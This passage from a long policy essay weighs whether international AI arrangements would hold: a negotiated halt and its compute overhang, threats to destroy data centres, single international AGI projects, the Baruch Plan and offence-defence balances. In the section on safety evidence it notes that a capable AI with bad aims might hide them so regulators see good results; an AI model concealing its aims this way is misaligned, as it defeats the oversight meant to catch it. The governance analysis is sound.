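The conversion is crude. An impaired deal may survive for years, so the hazard of outright collapse must be lower than 6.3 percent. The hazard is also unlikely to be constant, since it probably rises whenever a new president takes office and may rise through the 2030s as the gains from breaking out of the deal grow.

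The authors think even a well-run Plan S would plausibly collapse within a decade or so. This estimate is vaguer than their figure for Plan A but not obviously worse, so their preference for Plan A cannot rest mainly on it lasting longer. It depends on the condition each plan would leave the world in when it failed.

### The case that Plan A stores up danger

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that Plan A would leave the world in danger. The deal stops an intelligence explosion from starting, but meanwhile countries build the data centres that would make one much faster. He compares this to halting a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood.

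His figures come from the AI Futures Project's projections, in which total compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, or roughly a hundredfold overall. It grows fivefold again the next year and then about 60 percent a year until 2040, which is roughly another hundredfold. The project also estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase would therefore make it about 25 times faster, and a ten-thousandfold increase about 625 times faster.

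Suppose the explosion would have taken a year with 2030 compute. The table shows how long it would take if the deal broke down later, under Davidson's rule and under two more cautious assumptions.

| Assumption | Collapse in 2033 | Collapse in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Five times faster for each tenfold increase in compute | 15 days | 14 hours |
| Speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes | 37 days | 4 days |
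| Davidson's rule, but compute cannot shorten 5 percent of the work | 32 days | 19 days |

The last row reflects an objection that a reader of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raised on the forum LessWrong. If an experiment takes a week to show whether an idea worked, extra chips cannot produce the answer sooner, and compressing a year of research into a day would require avoiding nearly all such delays. The 5 percent figure is invented, but even a small amount of unavoidable waiting removes most of the difference between 2033 and 2040. The race could still be over in weeks.

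Uncertainty about how fast compute grows matters less, because even the slower explosion would be too fast for any government to negotiate in time. Under Davidson's rule, an explosion in 2040 would be about 240 times faster at one end of the AI Futures Project's range for compute growth after 2034, and about 1,600 times faster at the other.

Known algorithms add to the overhang. Companies would keep discovering and publishing better methods, and a group of governments called the Consortium would ban the dangerous ones. Anyone who left the deal could start using the banned methods almost immediately. During the 2030s, more companies and countries would also gain enough compute and knowledge to start their own intelligence explosion.

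Davidson expects this to make the pause more likely to fail, and to make the failure worse. If one project could reach superintelligence within a week, a government that suspected its rival of trying would be tempted to go first. Fearon describes the same problem with two gunslingers who are each tempted to shoot first.

### When a more dangerous collapse is a price worth paying

How much the overhang matters depends on how dangerous AI development would be without a deal. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion is already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster can hardly make things worse. But without a deal, a shortage of compute might prevent an explosion and keep the risk of extinction to only about 10 percent. In that case, Plan A could create a danger that would not otherwise have existed.

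The table applies the paper's 48 percent chance of failure to his two cases and to one in between. The numbers are invented, except for that figure and the 99 and 10 percent.

| Risk of catastrophe with no deal | Risk if the deal runs its course | Risk if it collapses | Overall risk with the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 30 percent | 99 percent | 63 percent |
| 50 percent | 15 percent | 70 percent | 41 percent |
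| 10 percent | 5 percent | 40 percent | 22 percent |

For someone in the middle row, the deal is worth signing unless the risk after a collapse exceeds 88 percent. For an optimist in the bottom row, the threshold is about 15 percent, so even a modest overhang could make it a bad deal. The authors are much closer to the pessimists. Kokotajlo thinks people would more likely than not lose control of AI under present racing conditions, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15 percent.

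The authors recommend Plan S to people who expect the deal to be stable, and Plan A to people who expect it to be unstable and think more capable AI would help with safety. Davidson's argument complicates this advice, because an overhang does the most harm when a deal is unstable. A government that doubts the deal will last therefore has reason to use the time quickly, but also to avoid building new data centres during it.

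Plan A would also make a later race more even, because public algorithms and new data centres would bring China, which now has far less compute, close to the American level. Davidson fears that China might then win, and that a Chinese victory would probably put one dictator in charge of the world. A further problem may be that, in Gan's model, near-equal rivals can hardly keep a pause. Friedman adds that the concessions most likely to attract Beijing are the ones Washington is least likely to accept.

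### Would a betrayed country destroy both sides' chips?

Plan A addresses the overhang mainly through mutually assured compute destruction. Kokotajlo says that if the deal broke down, he would want the world to return roughly to its position before the deal. Destroying the data centres that countries had built since the deal would remove most of the extra speed from a renewed race.

This works only if a government notices a violation, acts in time and is willing to act. Davidson doubts all three. Detection may be slow, and a delay of a few days could be too long if an intelligence explosion takes only a week or two. The destruction must also be quick, and it cannot erase what the violator has already learned. The arrangement becomes more complicated once a third power catches up. If the United States could reach only some of Europe's data centres and China could reach the rest, the United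 States would need China's help to destroy them all.

He worries most about whether countries would be willing to enforce the deal. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that launches first expects the other to retaliate, so neither launches. Under Plan A, the country that fires on its rival's data centres is the one enforcing the deal, and it expects to lose its own in return, so fear of retaliation discourages punishing a cheater as well as cheating.

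The punishment would also be enormously expensive. It would have to destroy the cheat's chip factories and robots as well as its data centres, because the cheat could use the factories and robots to rebuild the data centres. By the late 2030s, those factories and robots might make up most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia persuaded the American government to lift export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger pressure against destroying a whole economy.

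The threat could weaken as the economy grows. As a rough calculation, suppose a betrayed country can either destroy everything, losing a share *s* of what it values, or join the race, which ends in disaster with probability *q* and otherwise loses it nothing. It will choose destruction only if *q* is greater than *s*. When AI supplies a tenth of the economy, a 20 percent risk of disaster from racing is enough to justify destruction. When AI and robots supply 80 percent, leaders would have to believe that disaster was more than 80 percent likely. A larger overhang makes racing more dangerous, so *q* would also rise. But leaders can see their factories, while they would have to rely on experts, who might disagree, to judge the danger.

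The threat of punishment may also deter China more than the United States. In the story, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20 percent. Each country keeps a reserve outside the arrangement, in proportion to what it owned before the deal, and the United States holds 80 percent of those reserves to China's 8 percent. If China punished American cheating, its compute would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth of it. If the United States punished Chinese cheating, it would improve its relative position. China could work this out before signing.

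Countries might also trigger the destruction for reasons unrelated to cheating. The blogger 1a3orn, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, imagines China depending less on chips than the United States and deciding it would gain by crippling both economies. Radar can detect missiles in the air, but no instrument would detect the start of a dangerous AI advance, so a panel of experts would have to agree that one had begun, or probably had. Friedman worries about false alarms, because valuable and exposed data centres tempt a nervous government to strike, seize or sabotage them before its rival acts. Nuclear submarines are more stable deterrents because they can survive an attack and wait to respond.

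Thomas Larsen, another of the authors, accepts much of this. In a supplement to the story, he concludes that building the data centres is a good idea only if rapid growth brings large benefits and both the inspections and the compute destruction are reliable. Davidson disputes that the compute destruction would be reliable, and if he is right, the authors' case for growth fails.

### Freezing the chips and letting software advance

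Davidson proposes reversing Plan A. Governments would ban new chip factories and data centres but let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. No stock of unused chips would build up, so the race would be slower if the agreement collapsed. Each government would therefore have less reason to fear a sudden race.

Davidson admits that the AI might be harder to keep safe. With plenty of compute, developers can run very large models that reason in ordinary language, which people can read. Getting more ability out of the same chips may require models that reason in an internal code that nobody can read. He replies that developers will have to learn to align such models eventually. Better algorithms are also easier to steal or copy than data centres, so secret projects would benefit more, though stronger security would help.

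His best argument is that a freeze on chips is easier to reverse. If governments found they could not trust the new software, they could build more data centres. If they built first and then found that nobody would carry out the destruction, they would have to demolish hugely valuable property while it was in use. When a choice depends on things nobody yet knows, such as how well inspections work, there is a good case for starting with the option that is easier to undo.

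A reader commenting at Forethought thought the idea was worse than Plan A because software is less predictable. If someone discovered a way for AI to learn from far less data, progress would jump without any new chips. Governments would also have to judge each new algorithm individually, which is harder than counting chips. The AI Futures Project takes a similar view. One of its authors said that progress through compute is better than progress through algorithms, but added that this applies to a deal that the parties can reverse by destroying chips. The reply therefore depends on the threat to destroy chips, which Davidson doubts.

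Some critics would go further and shrink the overhang. As part of Plan S, a participant in the AI Futures Project discussion proposed destroying many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories use. He guessed that rebuilding would take ten to twenty years, giving governments time to revive a failed deal. If the project's rule also holds in reverse, which nobody has tested, cutting compute to a hundredth would make an intelligence explosion 25 times slower.

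One author replied that the proposal might be as good as Plan A or better, but objected that a secret project with 100,000 chips could matter far more in a world without data centres than in a world full of them. Over ten years, the project might improve its algorithms by a factor of ten or a hundred, which would undo much of the benefit of destroying the chips. The proposer answered that a country that had blown up its own chip factories would probably be too afraid of AI to cheat, and that a lead would be harder to exploit without a robot economy.

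Whether a long halt makes a return to racing more dangerous depends on what people build and learn during it. A stop that included chip production would leave a much smaller chip overhang than Plan A would, though the companies and workers who depended on the industry would be harder to persuade.

### Who decides that a halt may end

A halt could collapse, or the parties could agree that it had served its purpose. Under Plan A, the halt is meant to end when alignment is good enough for superintelligence, and Kokotajlo says the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. A movable target date is safer than a fixed one, but someone has to decide when to move it.

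Plan A has no global regulator. Each country regulates its own companies while the others watch. Plan A illustrates this with a hypothetical dispute in 2031 over a Chinese company's method for letting AI keep learning after its release. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and shout, and Xi Jinping agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too. In general, a practice ends up banned everywhere if most nations, weighted by their bargaining power, consider it unsafe.

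1a3orn objects that this is only half a deal. Agreements normally narrow what the parties can fight over. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, for example, exists to produce different outcomes from those raw power would dictate. Two governments that had put their economies at each other's mercy would want to know what happens between a complaint and the bombing of a data centre, and Plan A offers them only bargaining. He asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". He suspects the gap is not accidental, because a procedure that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing.

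One of the authors answered that the team had debated how much structure to include and chose to let governments handle disputes case by case. He would welcome a better procedure, but he thinks openness and the threat to compute would improve on the present race even without one. That is a fair argument that Plan A is better than no deal, but it does not address 1a3orn's point that governments may refuse to sign something so dangerous without rules for settling disputes.

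The lack of a procedure matters most when the two governments decide whether to end the halt, which is a far bigger decision than banning one training method. If both must agree to end it, the one that benefits from delay can refuse, and the other may eventually leave on its own. If either may end it, the halt lasts only as long as the more impatient government wants. Votes by other countries could break a tie, but neither power is likely to let them overrule it on a decision this large. An overhang also gives more leverage to a government that threatens to leave, because the prospect of it leaving becomes more frightening each year.

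A halt could also erode without anyone deciding to end it. In the AI Futures Project discussion, a critic imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a method that makes its AI slightly better. American officials suspect that the method also makes AI more capable, but their agency is small, slow and busy with other complaints. By the time they act, European and American companies have copied the method. No single step is worth a confrontation between presidents, so everybody accepts each one. The critic doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than half. He had more faith in limits on chips and factories, which are physical objects.

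### What evidence would be enough

A good decision procedure would still need reliable evidence that superintelligence was safe to build. Developers would make safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system will not cause a disaster. But Kokotajlo warns that the worst failures may stay hidden until it is too late, because a capable AI with bad aims might realise that it should conceal those aims. Regulators could then see a long series of good results from an unsafe system.

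The people judging the evidence would also want it to be favourable. Plan A's own accounts of how it might fail include regulators deferring to the companies they oversee and officials underestimating risks because they want to believe they have succeeded. Nate Soares of MIRI, who favours a full stop, similarly thinks that people working with AI on alignment would probably reach wrong answers and push ahead. According to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Soares would still not oppose trying Plan A, because he thinks it might produce evidence alarming enough to make world leaders switch to Plan S.

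Governments could agree on the tests in advance, before anyone knows whom the answer will favour. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested doing this for starting a slowdown. Optimists and pessimists would name the events, such as unemployment above 25 percent, that should make everyone more open to slowing down. Optimists could accept the list because they expect none of the events to happen. The same method might work for ending a halt, with a list of results that researchers in both countries would have to reproduce. Mowshowitz likes the idea in theory but asks who would honour it, since people have already rushed past many things they once considered obvious red lines.

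Waiting for better evidence has its own danger if the deal is fragile. At a hazard of 6.3 percent a year, a halt that began in 2029 would have only about a one in four chance of surviving until 2050. Suppose that ending the halt now carries a risk *e* of catastrophe, that a collapse carries a higher risk *c*, and that another year of research would lower *e* by some amount. Waiting is worthwhile only if that reduction is greater than

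*h* × (*c* − *e*) / (1 − *h*).

In the middle row of the earlier table, which uses invented figures, *e* is 15 percent and *c* is 70 percent, so another year of research must remove at least 3.7 percentage points of risk to justify extending the halt. If freezing chips brought *c* down to 50 percent, 2.4 points would be enough. Once research has lowered *e* to 5 percent, a halt with the larger overhang is worth extending only if one more year would remove 4.4 of the remaining 5 points. A government that let the overhang grow would therefore have reason to end the halt sooner and to accept more risk when it did.

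## Would a single international AI project hold together?

Unlike the parties to a halt, members of an international monopoly would have no AI programme of their own to restart, so they would worry mainly about who controlled the joint body.

### Three designs

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed the simplest version in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Only one institution in the world could legally develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the work people can. Member states would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations everywhere else, the same limit Scher and colleagues later chose. Researchers in the consortium would start with models about as capable as existing ones and build stronger ones only after proving those safe. Every member would enforce the ban and share the benefits, but only vetted scientists would see the research.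 Hausenloy and colleagues don't set voting shares or discuss whether governments would agree.

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, proposed a project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a worldwide satellite network. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares. Eight other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea) would hold 15 percent between them. Countries that kept to the rules would split 10 percent, and the project would sell the remaining 23 percent in stages to other countries and to companies. Countries would vote in proportion to their shares, and companies would have no votes.

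Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI, when to release a model and how to enforce the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The founders' consent is the stronger safeguard, because the United States could pass the two-thirds vote alone if companies bought the whole 23 percent. It would then hold 52 of at most 77 voting shares, or at least 67.5 percent, but would still need the consent of five of its eight partners. MacAskill's draft treaty contains only the two-thirds vote, so under that text the partners could lose their say over every decision.

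The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, would put most of the world's advanced computing power under an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources. The organization's model is the European Coal and Steel Community, through which, in the early 1950s, France, West Germany and four other countries pooled two industries essential to war. A strong executive could act quickly, while member governments and a parliament kept it in check. The strategy separates the power to build AI from the power to stop it. A minority of members, perhaps 30 percent, could switch off chips remotely. As a last resort, any state with the means could bomb the data centres.

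| | MAGIC | Forethought's plan | Multi-Sovereign strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | One secure site in a neutral country such as Singapore, or fewer than ten linked laboratories | Half the computing power in the United States, half in the other founders' countries | A few remote sites, starting with existing large data centres |
| Joining | Open to all countries | Open to countries and very large companies, but members can reject an applicant by a major decision | Open to any willing country, perhaps starting with a few European ones |
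| Leaving | No rule | No rule, but a new agreement must replace the treaty by 2045 or within five years of AGI, whichever is sooner | No rule, but other members could disable a defector's chips |

### The Baruch Plan

Governments came closest to a joint monopoly on a dangerous technology in 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) trace how the attempt failed.

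It began with a report by consultants who included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They thought inspections alone could not prevent secret bomb programmes, so they wanted a United Nations agency to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The agency would spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no side would have them all if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its plants and bombs in phases.

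President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier acceptable to Congress, to present the plan, and Baruch changed it. He left mining and refining to private companies and made a survey of Soviet resources the first step. He also wanted guaranteed punishment for violators, which the great powers could not veto in the UN Security Council. The consultants had left out penalties to avoid implying that they mistrusted the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *international control*, an American government history.

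Baruch presented the plan on 14 June. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which governments would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay.

Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, explained why Moscow would object to the order of steps in Baruch's plan. He argued that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to proceed. The uranium survey could also have revealed targets for American bombers. The newspaper *Pravda* asked why the United States could continue making bombs in the meantime.

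Gromyko's sequence would instead have exposed the United States, which would have given up its bombs before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. Its shrunken army could not have defended Europe without those bombs. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman refused any deal that abolished American weapons without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build its own. Both governments therefore faced the vulnerable moment Walter describes, and each wanted the other to go through it first.

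In public, the United States and the Soviet Union argued mostly about the veto, which mattered less. Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the voting rules said. Baruch had made so much of the issue that he had little room to compromise. In December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for his plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which ended its chances. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

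A better order of steps would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspectors. A Soviet physicist who advised the delegation expected any international agency to be American in practice. Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Many American officials expected their nuclear monopoly to last for years, so they saw little reason to give it up.

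Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that equally strong rivals might have reached a symmetrical bargain more easily, though Gan's model implies that such rivals would find it harder to keep.

### If one member seizes the project

The project's host country would be best placed to exploit Walter's vulnerable moment. In MacAskill's plan, the United States would host half the computing power. It could also block any action against itself, because enforcing the treaty takes two-thirds of the votes.

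The other founders would therefore need protection that does not depend on a vote. MacAskill proposes giving the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the data centres. He would also encrypt each model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and give every founder a piece, so that decrypting them would take two-thirds of the founders. Encryption protects stored copies better than running ones, because chips need decrypted weights to run a model, and the host country might be able to take the weights from the chips.

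Washington might refuse the switches, as MacAskill concedes in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of his plan. He mentions an alternative in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those, but that is a much weaker threat. If the allies owned half the chips and destroyed them all, an American intelligence explosion would slow only by a factor of about 1.6, according to the AI Futures Project's rule for compute.

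The Multi-Sovereign strategy's 30 percent threshold addresses another problem: a switch that is easy to use is also easy to misuse. Suppose ten members hold switches. In a normal year, each has a 5 percent chance of panicking and voting for a shutdown. After a real seizure, each has a 50 percent chance of acting in time. If they decide independently, the results are as follows.

| Members needed for a shutdown | Needless shutdown in a given year | Shutdown after a seizure |
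|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 40 percent | 99.9 percent |
| 3 of 10 | 1 percent | 95 percent |
| 6 of 10 | Almost zero | 38 percent |

A threshold of three out of ten does well on both counts, but the figures are invented. The threshold would work less well if allies panicked or hesitated together, as they tend to.

### If a member leaves with what it has learned

Britain gave up its own atomic bomb project during the Second World War and sent its scientists to join the American one as junior partners. After the war Congress cut off most of the cooperation. Britain restarted its programme and tested a bomb in 1952, using what its scientists had learned on the American project.

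Hausenloy and colleagues would try to contain knowledge by dividing research into compartments, monitoring scientists' lives, threatening them with prison for leaks, and barring those who leave from similar projects elsewhere. But a national government would have to enforce these rules, and a government that had just left the consortium would want its scientists to use what they knew. The American bomb project had about 130,000 workers and kept its purpose from the public, yet Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

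Losing access to hardware may be a better deterrent. In MacAskill's plan, the right to buy the best chips comes with membership. The Multi-Sovereign organisation would first cut an offender off from its best models, then from all advanced models and finally from computing power. Both penalties are weaker against a country that can make its own chips.

Evidence from civil wars suggests that the parties most likely to abandon an agreement are those disappointed by its results, as UNITA was after it lost Angola's 1992 election. A member of an international AI project that kept losing votes on how to use the AI would be in a similar position, which strengthens the case for guaranteeing benefits to members.

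According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for over a decade. It then had to compete with domestic systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and its members privatised it in 2001. Europe put nobody in danger by launching its own satellites, but if a few members of an AI monopoly started their own programmes, the race would resume.

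### If excluded states build a rival

A country left out of an AI monopoly might turn against it, as the groups shut out of Colombia's power-sharing deal did. MacAskill would leave China out of the founding group because he assumes Washington would insist on excluding it. He would encourage China to join later, and he would not make Taiwan a founder, partly to make it easier for China to join.

Countries outside the project would stay in good standing if they did not attack members or train models above 10^27 calculations without permission. In return they would get cheap but restricted access to the AI, trade in AI products, a share of the profits and a promise that the project would respect their sovereignty. Outsiders that broke these conditions would lose all AI-related trade. If every country qualified, China's automatic share would be about 1 percent, compared with 52 percent for the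 United States, though China could buy more by joining. Like Japan's naval quota, such an unequal deal might not satisfy China for long.

MacAskill also wants the project to do training runs three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it is far enough ahead to slow down safely. To Beijing, this would look like the rapid shift in power that leads to war in Powell's model. The project might soon be too strong for anyone to hold it to its promise to respect sovereignty. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) accepts that outsiders who fear such a project are more likely to steal its models, cut corners on safety or attack it.

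The Soviet Union built rivals to two earlier monopolies, with different results. Intersputnik, its alternative to the satellite network Intelsat, stayed tiny, partly because most Soviet long-distance communication was domestic. The Soviets ended the American nuclear monopoly by building a bomb within about four years. China's shortage of compute would make a rival AI project slow to build, but AI is closer to the bomb than to satellites in its importance to national survival.

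MAGIC would avoid this problem by admitting China from the start, but more people would have access to secrets and the US government would be less likely to accept the bargain.

### If insiders turn the project on its members

The people who run a joint project might threaten all its members at once. A governing board with the final say over an AI's instructions would also control the systems that AI built. Forethought thinks a private developer would be worse, because its chief executive might outwit or ignore the board. MacAskill would still hire companies to do the development, and relies on the founders to keep them in check.

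Under his plan, major decisions would include limits on what the AI may be trained to value, and those limits should stop it from being loyal to any one person or country. The Multi-Sovereign strategy would limit the organisation itself to using advanced AI for a few purposes, such as making AI safer and building defences. Its leaders would serve fixed terms, and national authorities would watch its work. Members could impose a pause against its wishes.

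If mixing staff matters more than sharing titles, as South Sudan's experience suggested, members could put their own engineers on every important team and have them report directly to their governments. This would make a secret takeover harder, but it would also give each government a way to spy, increasing the risk that a member leaves with what it has learned.

### A monopoly won by one country

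One country could also win the race and enforce a monopoly alone, without voting rules or an agreement about who disarms first. According to Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), an American national project would have to keep its lead, overcome technical limits, keep its models from terrorists, avoid a war, control its own AI, turn its lead into a decisive advantage and prevent a power grab at home. If it had an independent 80 percent chance of doing each, an invented figure, its chance of doing all seven would be only about 21 percent.

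Barnett and Scher rate the risks of war, loss of control and bad lock-in as high for a single international AI project. For an international halt, they rate war and loss of control as low and bad lock-in as medium. These ratings are judgements, and Barnett and Scher both work at MIRI, which favours a halt.

A country with a monopoly might not enforce it either. Between 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had the bomb, several American generals wanted to use force to stop the Soviet Union from getting it. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, called for the United States to threaten war. But the public was tired of war, and Truman did not attack. If a winner were willing to use force, the record of governments imposed by victors suggests that the order it imposed could last.

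One argument, made in 2026, is that hostile powers cannot race forever without one of them getting far enough ahead to disarm the rest. One country or coalition will therefore probably dominate within a lifetime, whether through war or by agreement. The winner would then have no rival to outrun, and should stop well short of superintelligence. It could use AI about as capable as skilled people to watch for forbidden weapons and secret AI projects, and making such AI trustworthy should be much easier than aligning a superintelligence. On this view, a negotiated halt today would be better, but dominance is the latest point at which AI development should stop.

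Such a pause would depend on the winner's continued restraint. It would have no commitment problem between rivals, because no rival could break out. If a new leader took office every four years, each could have at most a 2.7 percent chance of ending the pause for it to have an even chance of lasting a century. The people in charge would also have become rich and powerful by scaling up AI, and their AI advisers might recommend scaling it further.

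The premise that lasting stability requires a single authority may also be wrong. Around 1950, Russell predicted that by the end of the century the world would have a single government or would have suffered a catastrophe. Neither happened, because the nuclear powers deterred each other. People who expect one power to dominate reply that weapons changed less in those decades than Russell expected, and that AI will speed up weapons development again.

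### When a durable arrangement is a bad one

If no member could seize, leave or defeat the project, no one could remove it if it became oppressive. Suppose that a well-run project has a 1 percent chance each year of becoming a tyranny, and that people have a 10 percent chance each year of reforming it if it does. Their chance of living under tyranny is then 9 percent after thirty years and still 9 percent after a century. If the project's strength cuts the yearly chance of reform to 0.1 percent, the chance of living under tyranny is 26 percent after thirty years and 61 percent after a century. These numbers are invented, but they show how extra durability can make the average outcome worse.

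Forethought wants a coalition of democracies to run the first project to build AGI, which it thinks might become a de facto world government. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join the project. It also argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people adds far more diversity of moral views than going from hundreds of millions to eight billion. That may be true, but it doesn't protect the billions of people who have no vote from those who do.

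Forethought would also fix each country's voting weight, because if votes followed population, a country could gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. But fixed weights would become less fair as real populations changed, and under MacAskill's treaty the United States could veto any amendment.

His main protection against lock-in is to make the first agreement temporary, as Intelsat's was. In 1964 the United States had about 60 percent of Intelsat's votes, and the interim rules guaranteed it at least 50.5 percent, though important decisions still needed some allied support. The definitive agreements of 1973 capped the American share at 40 percent. According to Forethought, everyone had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the allies could wait, and Washington used its early control while it lasted. With AI, the leader's advantage might keep growing, which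 would give the leader little reason to give up votes when the first agreement expired.

MacAskill's draft does not specify what happens if the members miss that deadline. If the interim rules continued, the country they favour could stall indefinitely. If the rules lapsed, the monopoly would be a pause with a known end date. The European Coal and Steel Community's treaty expired in 2002 after fifty years, but by then its members had built a wider union that could take over its work.

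## Would a balance of defence or of mutual threats last?

Plans for a defensive balance in AI often treat strong defence and certain retaliation as the same thing, but they fail in different ways. Strong defence works whatever the attacker's motives, whereas a threat of retaliation works only if the attacker believes it and would hate to lose what it puts at risk.

### When defence works and looks like defence

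Governments that arm to protect themselves often frighten their neighbours. Before 1914 Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its sea lanes open, and a navy that strong was bound to threaten German trade and colonies. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) asked what makes this problem less severe.

A balance is more likely to last if defence has the advantage, meaning that holding territory is easier than taking it. A government can then cancel out a rival's build-up by spending less than the rival did. Suppose a rival buys $100 million of weapons and each reply needs to be only half as large as the move before it. The replies shrink to $50 million, $25 million and so on, and the whole race costs less than $200 million. If each reply had to be 50% larger than the last move, spending would keep growing and the race would have no natural end.

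It also helps if governments can tell defensive arms, such as forts, from offensive ones. When they can, peaceful governments can recognise each other, notice early when somebody starts preparing an attack, and agree to ban offensive weapons. Jervis admits that many weapons are hard to classify. In 1973 Egypt used anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive, to cover its attack on Israel.

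| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals cannot tell offensive arms from defensive ones | Most dangerous, because peaceful states have to behave like aggressors | Rivals alarm each other, but all of them may still be safe |
| Rivals can tell them apart | Aggression can pay, but peaceful states get a warning | Safest |

AI falls into several of these categories at once. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair a program or break into it, so a rival cannot judge the owner's intentions from the model. Air filters and disease tests, by contrast, do not threaten anyone.

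Leaders can also be wrong about whether attack or defence has the advantage. In 1914 they expected attackers to win quickly, but trenches and machine guns produced a deadlock. Jervis thinks that if they had known this beforehand, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. Between the wars, Britain and France expected defence to keep its advantage, while Germany developed fast armoured warfare to overcome it. A defensive advantage gives any government that dislikes the existing order a reason to look for ways to overcome that advantage.

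Montgomery's *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (2006) adds that strong defence makes it harder to prove peaceful motives. If defence is the best investment for everyone, aggressors will buy it too, so a peaceful state has to make a large concession to distinguish itself from them. Two AI rivals with excellent defences might therefore be safe from each other for years without gaining the trust they would need for a later agreement.

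### Why more investment can help attackers before defenders

AI lets both sides do more of what they already do, such as searching software for flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled what happens when attacker and defender increase their efforts together. If a program has 100 unknown flaws and each side finds some of them at random, the attacker can use only those the defender misses. An attacker who finds *A* flaws while the defender finds *D* can expect to have *A* × (1 − *D*/100) usable ones.

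| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable flaws for the attacker |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 100 | 0 |

As both sides get better at finding flaws, the attacker benefits until each can find half of them, and after that the defender benefits. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in invasions. Small armies leave gaps in a long front, which an attacker can exploit by concentrating its troops. Suppose that the front has ten crossing points, each with room for one unit from each side, and that the defenders spread out evenly and can stop twice their own number. If both armies have one unit, 0.8 of a unit gets through. If both have three units, 1.2 units get through, and if both have five, none do.

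Missile defence is probably an exception. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile and each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of hitting, 9 percent of the missiles get past. That is about one missile in a salvo of ten and 90 in a salvo of 1,000, so growth on both sides favours the attacker at every scale. The defender can hardly avoid this by launching far more interceptors, because they would get in each other's way.

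The software model favours the defender by assuming that nobody adds new flaws, although programmers do so all the time, and that a flaw is harmless once the defender knows about it. But it also assumes that the two sides search independently. If both use similar AI models, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender.

The transition from a world that favours attackers to one that favours defenders may also be dangerous. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worse when attackers have a large advantage, because war is likely, though the wars tend to be short and small. They do worst in between, where they need heavy arms to deter each other and fight large wars when deterrence fails.

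### Building defensive technology first

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, calls for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means deliberately developing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones, without giving more power to a central authority. He thinks that where attack is easy, people fight until the strongest rules, or someone poses as a protector and stays in charge for good. On this view, strong defence keeps a balance of power from collapsing into a monopoly.

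Buterin imagines a new virus in 2042. An update lets cheap air testers detect it within a day or so, and instructions for making a vaccine are ready within weeks. Filtered air has already slowed the spread, so the outbreak dies out once 60 percent of people wear masks or stay at home when a test warns them. To illustrate with invented infection rates, suppose each infected person would otherwise infect four others. Clean air cuts that to two, and the precautions cut it to 0.8, so the outbreak shrinks. With the precautions alone, the rate would be 1.6 and the virus would keep spreading.

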